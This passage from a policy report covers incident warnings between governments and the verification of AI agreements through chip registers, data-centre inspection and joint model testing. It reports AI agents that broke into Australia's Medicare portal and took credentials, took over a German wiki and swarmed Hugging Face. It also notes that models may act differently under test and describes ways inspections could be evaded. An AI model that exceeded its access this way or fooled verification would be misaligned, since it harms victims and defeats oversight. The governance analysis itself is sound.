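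Emails tabled in the Australian parliament show how long each step of the warning took. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard nine days later. The news therefore took 92 days from the break-in to reach the prime minister's office, with about 54 days passing before OpenAI documented the incident, 29 before it told Services Australia, and 9 within the Australian government.

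OpenAI sent the email at 2.42 a.m. to an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and read the message almost 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon. They confirmed the flaw the following Tuesday. Bot Mutiny reports that the agency first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, so the reply took 12 days. Earlier in the month, Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's head, Sam Altman. According to Marles, Altman did not mention the matter.

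Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that staff had seen a technical problem and so wanted to contact technical people. In hindsight, Kwon thought it would have been better to go directly to government officials (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). OpenAI had also waited to finish its investigation. "It is better to inform, even with partial information," Kwon said (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). The company now promises immediate notice and regular updates, and says it would support mandatory reporting.

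The email was a fairly good alert in other respects. It explained how the agent had got in and what it had done, and offered a briefing with evidence. But it said OpenAI had found no sign that the model had accessed credentials, the passwords and keys that open other systems. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the company said in its public post on 28 September that the model had retrieved some. Services Australia needed to know this to decide which passwords to change. A first notice that says checks are unfinished is more useful than one that reassures too soon.

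Some of the facts are still in dispute. Neither OpenAI nor the government has released the agent's activity logs. The cyber security publication The Record examined old versions of the portal and found that it let guests run some queries, so the site may have allowed some of what the agent did. OpenAI has since said that its models reached the systems of three other Australian bodies. The company told one of them only on 24 September because it had judged the access too minor to disclose, under a threshold it has not published.

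A channel between governments would not have prevented most of this delay, because the facts stayed inside a company for 83 days. In another case, OpenAI officials knew for weeks that a group of the company's agents had taken over a German wiki before the company acknowledged it, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, which cites Reuters. Xiao calls the general problem an "expertise-authority gap," in which companies and specialists know the most about frontier AI but governments have the authority to manage a crisis.

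### One incident, hour by hour

Suppose a firm in country A tests an AI agent overnight by having it compare waiting times for surgery. At 00.00 GMT the agent breaks into a booking system that 40 hospitals in country B share. It leaves a program on the servers to collect data, and the program overloads them. By 03.00 the hospitals are cancelling operations. At 05.00 the firm's monitoring software flags the traffic and an engineer stops the agent, but the program in B keeps running. At 06.00 B's cyber security team traces the traffic to a data centre in A. B's leaders will meet at 12.00 to decide whether this is an attack.

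The engineer must tell a manager who is allowed to call the government, a technical agency must check the story, and a duty officer must send it. If all goes well, the first notice leaves A at 09.00:

> At about 00.00 GMT today, an AI agent that a company in our country was testing entered a hospital booking system in yours without permission. The company stopped the agent at 05.00. It left a program on the servers, which is probably still running. We are certain when and how the agent got in, because the company's logs show both. We believe, but have not confirmed, that the agent changed no patient records. To remove the program, delete the file named in the annex and block the two addresses listed there. You can reach the company's engineer at the number below. Please confirm receipt by 10.00. We will write again at 12.00.

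The table applies this to three pairs, and its timings are guesses. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's main contact for AI developers, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is China's main AI regulator.

| Hour | US firm, Chinese hospitals | Mainland firm, Taiwanese hospitals | US firm, Iranian hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 07.00 | Firm calls CAISI | Firm calls the CAC | Firm calls CAISI |
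| 08.00 | Officials ask which department should send the notice | CAC asks the office that handles Taiwan policy | State Department prepares a note for the Swiss |
| 09.00 | Embassy in Beijing starts telephoning | No one has authority to write to Taipei | Note goes to the Swiss foreign ministry |
| 11.00 | A Chinese official has the note and is waiting for instructions | Still waiting | Swiss diplomats deliver it to Iran's foreign ministry |
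| 12.00 | Leaders meet, perhaps without a technical opinion | Leaders meet with no message | Leaders meet; the Revolutionary Guards may not have seen it |

**The United States and China.** The new AI channel would be the obvious route if it were working. The military line is too slow, since Karson and Koh note that a call requires 48 hours' notice. A call requested at 09.00 would take place 45 hours after the leaders' meeting. The older hotline between the capitals went unanswered after the American bombing of China's Belgrade embassy in 1999. The embassies would probably get a note to somebody in time, but a diplomat who receives a file name and two network addresses may not know whom to give them to. The message would most likely stall before it got from the foreign ministry to a technician who could test it.

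**China and Taiwan.** A warning from the mainland to Taiwan would stall before it was sent. Beijing stopped answering Taipei's semi-official foundation in 2016, and a mainland regulator would be taking a political risk by writing to Taiwan's government on its own authority. Taipei would have reason to suspect a deliberate attack, since Taiwanese investigators identified a suspect on the mainland after ransomware struck Mackay Memorial Hospital in Taipei in February 2025.

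It is better for specialists to write to each other without using official titles. Computer emergency teams from both sides were founding members in 2003 of APCERT, an Asia-Pacific network that counts its members by "economies" and runs joint drills. A mainland team could send the file name and addresses to its Taiwanese counterpart as an ordinary technical report. Health officials have managed something similar. In January 2020, with official dialogue already suspended, Beijing let two Taiwanese experts visit Wuhan to look into the Covid-19 outbreak. The visit needed Beijing's permission and came about two weeks after Taipei began asking questions, so it is better evidence that such contact can be tolerated than that it can be fast.

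**The United States and Iran.** Switzerland, as protecting power, would carry the note and could probably deliver it within a few hours. Iran's foreign ministry does not command the forces that would retaliate, so the United Arab Emirates could pass a copy to the Revolutionary Guards. Iranian officials would have reason to doubt that the incident was an accident. They would remember Stuxnet, the malicious program that wrecked centrifuges at Natanz around 2010 and that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, and the United States would have bombed Iran that same year.

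Each question and answer would have to go through the Swiss as well. If a message takes two hours in each direction, B's engineers wait four hours to learn what a single line in the annex means. The first notice to Iran should therefore include everything needed to remove the program, even if that delays it by an hour. The company's lawyers would also want to know whether American sanctions allow its engineer to help an Iranian hospital, and the government could settle this in advance.

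### How AI accidents differ from nuclear ones

A reactor accident leaves radiation that neighbours can measure. Moscow could not have hidden Chernobyl for long, and every government with a reactor knows it could not hide a similar accident either. An AI agent may leave only logs on a company's computers and traces on the victim's, which the victim may misread or never check. A government gains little by reporting an incident that nobody can trace to it, so a promise to warn is least reliable when the damage is hard to notice, as with stolen data. In the hospital case the damage is obvious, and A has a strong reason to call.

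Even when the victim sees the damage, it may blame the wrong government. After a nuclear accident, wind patterns and the mix of radioactive elements point to a particular reactor. But an AI agent can work through servers rented in a third country, and B's investigators might spend the first day accusing that country's government.

The 1986 convention already covers accidents at privately owned plants within a state's jurisdiction, and it works because governments license those plants and require them to report. AI developers face looser rules. California's SB 53 gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In the invented case, B's leaders meet after 12 hours, before even the shorter deadline. California also has no duty to tell a foreign government about an incident.

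An AI incident can leave less time for a warning than a nuclear accident. Chernobyl's fallout took about two days to reach Sweden, so a warning on the first afternoon would still have been useful. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes the July hack of Hugging Face as the work of 700 OpenAI agents acting as a swarm. A group that size can try hundreds of systems in the time it takes an official to find the right person to call. Technical teams will have to cut off traffic first and ask permission afterwards, and the diplomatic message will mainly explain what has already happened.

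Openly published models have no nuclear equivalent. Companies such as China's Moonshot AI let anyone download their models and run them on their own machines. If a criminal gang in a third country used one against American hospitals, Moonshot would have no logs and no way to switch the model off. American officials might recognise the model as Chinese and suspect Beijing. In such a case, the useful part of the 1971 agreement is the right to ask for information. Washington could send its evidence and ask whether Beijing recognises the activity. Beijing could answer that it does not and share what its engineers know about the model's weaknesses.

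### Whether an alert can do harm

An alert can reveal a capability. As with a sandbox escape, explaining how the agent got in also exposes a weakness, here in software that A's own hospitals may use. B can find the method on its own servers within days, but A can take weeks to fix the software across the country. A could immediately send B instructions for removing the agent, which would give B most of what it needs, and explain later how the agent got in.

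B may simply not believe the notice. Removal instructions that B can test make it more believable, and a short calculation shows by how much. Suppose that B's officials put the chance of an attack at 80%. They expect the instructions to work nine times in ten if the notice is honest, and one time in ten if it is a trick. If they delete the file and the servers recover, the chance of an attack falls to

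(0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 ÷ 0.26, or about 31%.

If the instructions fail, it rises to about 97%. A reassurance with nothing to test would have left it near 80%.

A careful attacker, however, might reveal a small intrusion to hide a bigger one, and would then make sure the instructions worked. If B thinks an attacker would do this half the time, working instructions lower its estimate of the chance of an attack only to about 69%. An attacker could also send a repair program with the notice that opens a new way in. A should therefore send instructions in plain text for B's engineers to carry out themselves, and B should refuse to run anything A supplies.

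This objection has no complete answer. A government planning to start a war the next morning would not care that a false alert would ruin the channel. B can limit the damage by treating an alert as a reason to postpone retaliation while keeping its defences up and continuing to search its other networks. Repeated false alerts are easier to deal with. If someone has kept a record, a government that reports its fifth accidental intrusion into the same power grid will not get the benefit of the doubt. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a joint review after each incident, much like the annual meetings of the American and Soviet navies.

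### What the US–China channel still lacks

By mid-November 2026, neither government had defined "incident" or said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent described the channel as a way for either government to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. That description covers the invented hospital case. It less clearly covers a Chinese model that a gang has downloaded, since Beijing is not running the model.

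Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department, which already runs a centre that exchanges nuclear notifications with other governments, host the American end of the channel with technical support from CAISI. China's foreign ministry would work with the CAC, or the CAC could lead so that notices reach technicians without first going up the political chain. They prefer civilian agencies because Beijing tends to cut military contacts first during disputes. But trade negotiators run the talks, and their offices are not an obvious place to keep engineers on call overnight.

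Having the same kind of official at both ends of the line matters as much as choosing the right agencies. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the 2024 Geneva meeting stalled because political and technical counterparts did not match up. The same mismatch on a telephone line would connect a diplomat in one capital to an engineer in the other.

Chinese and American specialists largely agree on what is missing. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two sides need named contact points, incident categories and emergency procedures, and that none of these requires strategic trust first. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thought the mechanism was easily achievable but doubted that the two governments would use it effectively. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want Washington and Beijing to make a habit of talking before a crisis.

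Lim and Kok also list the private sector as a missing element, and after the Medicare case this looks like the most urgent gap. Karson and Koh admit that both countries' domestic systems for reporting AI incidents are underdeveloped, but would open the channel anyway because those systems could take too long to mature. They are probably right, since a channel that carries late and incomplete notices is still better than none. But if an American incident followed the Australian timetable, the duty officer would have nothing to report for nearly three months, even with a perfect connection to Beijing.

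## Verifying AI commitments, and Taiwan's part in them

Governments that promise to warn each other of AI accidents need a working communication channel more than they need inspectors, but a promise to limit what they do with AI needs someone to check it. In the earlier example of a limit on AI training, inspectors had to catch more than half of all breaches if the penalty for cheating (*F*) was 2 points. How close AI inspections could come to that rate depends mostly on what the two governments have promised.

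### Which promises governments could check

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from an Oxford University research group, sorts possible AI agreements by whether governments could verify them now and after five years of serious effort. It uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers can split training among many small data centres with little loss. Governments can already check a project in which they pool money and computers. They cannot yet check compliance with rules about what runs inside each other's data centres, but Harack and colleagues expect five years of work to make this possible. The same effort would allow only limited verification of agreements on AI-enabled weapons.

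The table applies this and later research to promises that Washington and Beijing might make.

| Promise | Could a distrustful rival check it today? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Declare where large chip clusters are | Mostly, for sites that draw more than about 10 MW | Ways to find small or disguised sites |
| Keep training runs below a limit | Only with inspectors on site or the chips switched off | Devices, trusted by both sides, that show what chips are doing |
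| Test models before release | In part, if the developer cooperates | Test computers that could withstand an attack by a great power |
| Restrict AI research | Barely | Ways to monitor small teams |
| Keep humans in military decisions | No | Access to the rival's command systems |

The last promise is the one Trump and Xi reportedly made in Shenzhen. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how it will work. A rival could check it only by watching officers in a command post, which no army would allow.

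*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains that if governments control only compute, AI will keep improving through better data and algorithms. Limits on research are difficult too, but few people can push the frontier at present, and they need compute to test their ideas, so inspectors would at least know whom to interview. This will help less as AI takes over more of the research.

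Compute is easier to control than algorithms, which a thief can copy in seconds. Chips are physical objects, and a cluster of them needs a building, a power supply and a lot of cooling.

### What a large training run looks like from outside

Developers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for international AI agreements, two of which would ban runs above 10^27 operations. Suppose that a chip can do 4 × 10^15 operations a second but manages only 40% of that in practice, because it spends much of its time waiting for data. The run then takes

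10^27 ÷ (4 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 6.25 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 7.2 million chip-days.

That is about 72,000 chips running for 100 days. If each chip draws 1.5 kW, including its share of the cooling, the site needs about 108 MW, roughly as much as 90,000 American homes use.

Satellites can find a site of that size without anybody's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite images reliably reveal data centres above 10 MW, mainly because of their cooling equipment. A 10 MW data centre can fit into a building of 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers, and only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. Their evidence comes from Joshua Clymer's image-recognition program, which found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the threshold rests on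 this single study, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Electricity records can confirm the finding, since a data centre draws nearly the same power at night as by day. But bitcoin mines and some factories do too, and the United States could not see Chinese utility records unless China shared them.

Cheaper training erodes all this. Suppose that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third every year.

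| Years from now | Chips needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72,000 | 108 MW |
| 1 | 24,000 | 36 MW |
| 2 | 8,000 | 12 MW |
| 3 | 2,700 | 4 MW |

In the third year the site becomes too small for satellites to find reliably. The governments could lower the legal limit each year to match, but a small building would still be hard to recognise. More efficient chips shrink the site further, and a developer willing to wait can use fewer chips.

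A stricter limit has this problem from the start. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants to halt progress towards AI far beyond human ability. By the same arithmetic, a run of that size takes 72 chips 100 days, and 72 chips fit into one server rack. The proposal would therefore also require every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to be in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the limit. But they cost only about $500,000 in 2025, so inspectors would have to keep track of equipment that a small company can afford.

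### Counting chips

A chip register would record each AI chip from manufacture onward. The factory would give the chip a number, and every later owner would report where it is. Inspectors would visit a sample of sites and check the chips there against the register. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track new chips because so few companies make them. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins a processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

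With so few suppliers, inspectors could check one company's figures against another's, much as nuclear inspectors check that a plant's nuclear material accounts balance. Suppose each AI chip uses eight memory stacks and the memory makers report selling 8 million stacks, enough for a million chips. If the packaging plants report making only 900,000 chips, someone has to account for the other 800,000 stacks. They may just be in a warehouse, but they could also be in 100,000 unregistered chips, more than the 72,000 needed for the large run.

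Inspectors could learn roughly where a chip is without visiting it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes on-site visits as established but invasive, and location checks by response time as new and non-invasive. A trusted server sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km away. A chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and answers from elsewhere.

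### Looking inside a data centre

A register shows where chips are but not what they are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four claims to check: that the developer's declared work is genuine, that the declared models have passed the required tests, that the chips at known sites did nothing else, and that there are no hidden sites. As with nuclear material, a government planning to cheat would falsify the claim that is hardest to check, probably the one about hidden sites.

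Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence, all aimed at work that occupies thousands of chips for months. Security features built into the chips can record what the chips run. Devices on the cables between chips can copy the traffic for later analysis, and sensors such as power meters can show how hard the chips are working. The other three layers are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying.

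Inspectors can use the power meters together with reruns. Suppose a company divides its record of the 10^27 run into 100,000 stretches, each about 86 seconds long, and has falsified 5% of them to hide forbidden work. Inspectors pick 60 at random and repeat them on their own chips. The chance that all 60 are genuine is 0.95^60, or about 5%, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of catching the company. The reruns take about 4,300 chip-days, which a cluster of 500 chips could do in nine days. Inspectors use the meters to check for work that the company left out of the record. If the declared work should have drawn 100 MW and the meters show 108, the company has to explain the extra 8 MW.

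These figures overstate how well the method works, because a careful cheat would design false records to survive a rerun. Baker and colleagues list detecting such records as an unsolved problem, and they expect governments to be able to evade the layers that depend on chips and sensors until much more research is done. Harack and colleagues think engineers could build and install devices outside the chips within months if governments pushed hard. New features inside chips would take years, and a rival could not confirm that a finished chip contains nothing else without destroying it.

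The three human layers need little preparation. If each independently had a 30% chance of exposing a violation, their combined chance would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, which is enough when *F* is 2. But employees who would not report a violation would probably also lie about it in an interview. If interviews add nothing, the chance falls to 51%. Both figures may be too high for China, where a whistleblower would have nowhere safe to go.

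Governments could also put inspectors in data centres. Under the plan by Scher and colleagues, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve any run above 10^22 operations in writing, on site, before it started. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Checking that a site has shut down is far easier than supervising it. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, argues in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean closing data centres, and that better verification tools would let them reopen. Closure would also stop the chatbots and business software that run on the same chips, so governments are unlikely to agree to a pause while closure is the only option.

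### Testing a model without seeing it

Suppose that government A has promised to test new models for help with biological weapons, and B doubts that it does. B will not hand over its own test questions, because they contain dangerous knowledge and A's company could train the model to pass them. A's company will not hand over the model. Harack and colleagues describe a way for each to keep its secret:

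1. While the company trains the model, a device in its data centre calculates a fingerprint, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single number in the model. B receives the code but cannot reconstruct the model from it.
2. A and B build a separate data centre together, and each inspects everything in it.
3. The company brings the encrypted model there. The computers calculate the fingerprint again, and if the two codes match, B knows this is the model the company trained.
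4. B loads its test, also encrypted. Both sides have read the program that runs the test, but neither can see the other's data.
5. Only the agreed result comes out, for instance a score.

Part of this already works. Harack's *AI Verification* (2026) describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which all sides inspected the code and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. Some Nvidia chips can also keep data hidden while processing it. Harack thinks these features are probably good enough for commercial models, but that it might be foolhardy to rely on them if the United States or China tried hard to break them. The three participants in the demonstration were also on good terms, so it did not test how well the method would work between opponents.

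The first step would require both sides to trust the device that takes the fingerprint. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes recording and timestamping the traffic on the link between a data centre and the outside world. The operator must later show that its declared work matches that traffic. This avoids the need for a processor that both governments trust, which may be the hardest thing to agree on.

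A good test score still proves less than it seems to. Dong (2026), who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that models change quickly and may behave differently when they recognise a test, so verification has to be continuous. The public may also get a different model from the one tested. That is easy to check if the company publishes the model, as many of China's best developers do, because anyone can download it and calculate its fingerprint. Most leading American models stay on their owners' computers, so Beijing would have to take more on trust than Washington.

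### Why a chip register has to include Taiwan

TSMC makes most of its advanced chips in Taiwan, and Taiwan's government intends to keep it that way. The government's "N-2 rule" stops the company from taking its most advanced production methods abroad, according to a contributor to DigiChina's forum on the May 2026 summit. A register of new AI chips would therefore need data from companies under a government that Beijing does not recognise and that has no seat at the US–China talks. Another contributor thinks reliance on Taiwan-made chips is already awkward for Beijing because it is a reminder of how important the island has become. A register that began in Taiwanese factories would be a further reminder of that importance.

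Plans for chip agreements seldom dwell on Taiwan's disputed status. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an agreement under which members would not export large quantities of the best AI chips to countries without approved safeguards, and lists Taiwan among the "key compute producer states". Calling Taiwan a state would be enough for Beijing to reject the plan.

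Scher and colleagues propose that Taiwan adhere to their agreement as it does to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, through a three-way arrangement with the United States and the inspecting body, or by declaring that it considers itself bound and will admit inspectors. The other two routes in the table, reporting by companies and an industry body, come from this report's analysis, not from published proposals, as do the judgements about all three.

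| Route | Who makes the commitment | What Beijing would learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way arrangement | Taiwan's authorities, Washington and an inspecting body | The inspectors' findings | Washington would vouch for a count of its own chips |
| Reporting by companies | TSMC and the companies that design the chips | Shipments, through a neutral office | Nobody checks the reports on site |
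| Industry body | National and regional trade associations | Total production | Totals do not show where chips go |

The three-way arrangement is the only route that would let inspectors into a Taiwanese factory. The nuclear precedent is weaker than it looks, though, because the IAEA inspected Taiwan to make sure it did not build a bomb, an outcome neither Washington nor Beijing wanted. In a chip agreement, Taiwan would instead provide evidence about whether the United States and China were complying. Most of TSMC's AI chips go to American companies, so Beijing would be relying on the United States to guarantee the chip count.

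The timing is also worse than it was for Taiwan's nuclear agreement, which was in place before Beijing had a say at the IAEA. In the body that Scher and colleagues propose, China would be a founding member with a veto, so Taiwan could take part only if Beijing agreed beforehand. Beijing might agree, since it would gain a reliable count of American chips without talking to Taipei. It came to tolerate nuclear inspections in Taiwan in much the same way.

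**Reporting by companies.** A company can send figures to a neutral office without implying anything about anyone's status. There is a partial precedent from 2021, when the US Commerce Department asked chipmakers for information about their stocks and orders during a worldwide chip shortage. TSMC replied, but said it had not disclosed data on individual customers, which is the data a register would most need. Companies such as Nvidia, which design and sell the chips, know where most of them went, and Washington could require them to report it.

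Taiwan's government could still block the reports, since it has laws to protect its chip industry's secrets. It would want something in return for allowing them, such as a role in the body that runs the register, which Beijing would want to refuse. The office could make the reports less contentious by listing each factory under a number, with no column for the country.

Chipmakers' associations from both sides of the Taiwan Strait already belong to the World Semiconductor Council, with Taiwan's association taking part as "Chinese Taipei". Officials who follow the council's work meet at a "Governments/Authorities Meeting on Semiconductors". Like the phrase "state or authority" that American diplomats tried in 1960, that name avoids the question of whether every participant represents a government. The council could publish yearly totals of AI chips, a modest extension of its work. But it is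 a trade association, with no power to inspect its members and little reason to embarrass them.

The company route seems the best place to start, with totals from the industry body as a check. The two South Korean memory makers would provide another check that does not depend on Taiwan, although the third maker, Micron, produces much of its memory there. If the figures from these three sources kept disagreeing, inspectors would have to visit the factories, and only the three-way arrangement would work.

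### What a register would miss

China also makes AI chips at home. Taiwanese data would not cover them, so Beijing would have to admit inspectors to its own factories. As Chinese companies replace foreign chips with domestic ones, a register based on Taiwanese data would cover nearly all of America's chips but a shrinking share of China's, so Beijing would become more interested in it and Washington less. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because such plants are so large and complex, so the difficulty is getting access to known factories.

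The number of chips someone would have to smuggle depends on the limit. A 10^27 run with stolen or diverted chips would require moving 72,000 of them without anyone noticing a gap in the records. A 10^24 run would require only 72.

A register that starts now would also miss the chips that companies have already bought. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.12 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after a more thorough search. If those are about as fast as H100s, they could do three runs of 10^27 operations at once. Most of them probably belong to ordinary businesses that nobody has asked, and no single owner is likely to have more than a fraction. The governments would still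 have to ask, and each would have to believe the other's answers.

The biggest obstacle is that neither government wants inspectors. Much of the research leaves this problem out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes strong political support, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyse questions of sovereignty or commerce. Washington accuses Chinese companies of copying American models, so it is unlikely to invite Chinese engineers into the buildings where those models run. Armies also use AI, and Harack and colleagues suggest keeping AI data centres away from military sites so that inspectors can visit the data centres without seeing the military sites.

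Beijing will also be suspicious of tools that began as export enforcement, and methods that Washington has used to police Chinese buyers are poor candidates for neutral verification. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* presents checks on exported chips as a way to test methods for later AI agreements. But in July 2025, after members of the US Congress had proposed location tracking for exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip.

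Researchers in both countries are more willing to cooperate than their governments. Dong argues against waiting for trust before cooperating, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on arms control without it. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western authors including Jeffrey Ding, calls for research on verification that both countries can trust, and cautions that the methods vary in maturity. In August 2026 IFP, a Washington think tank, recommended that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Trade negotiators could arrange a first trial without agreeing on any limit on AI. Using one ordinary commercial data centre in each country would put few secrets at risk, and the trial would show whether engineers from both sides can agree on power meter readings.
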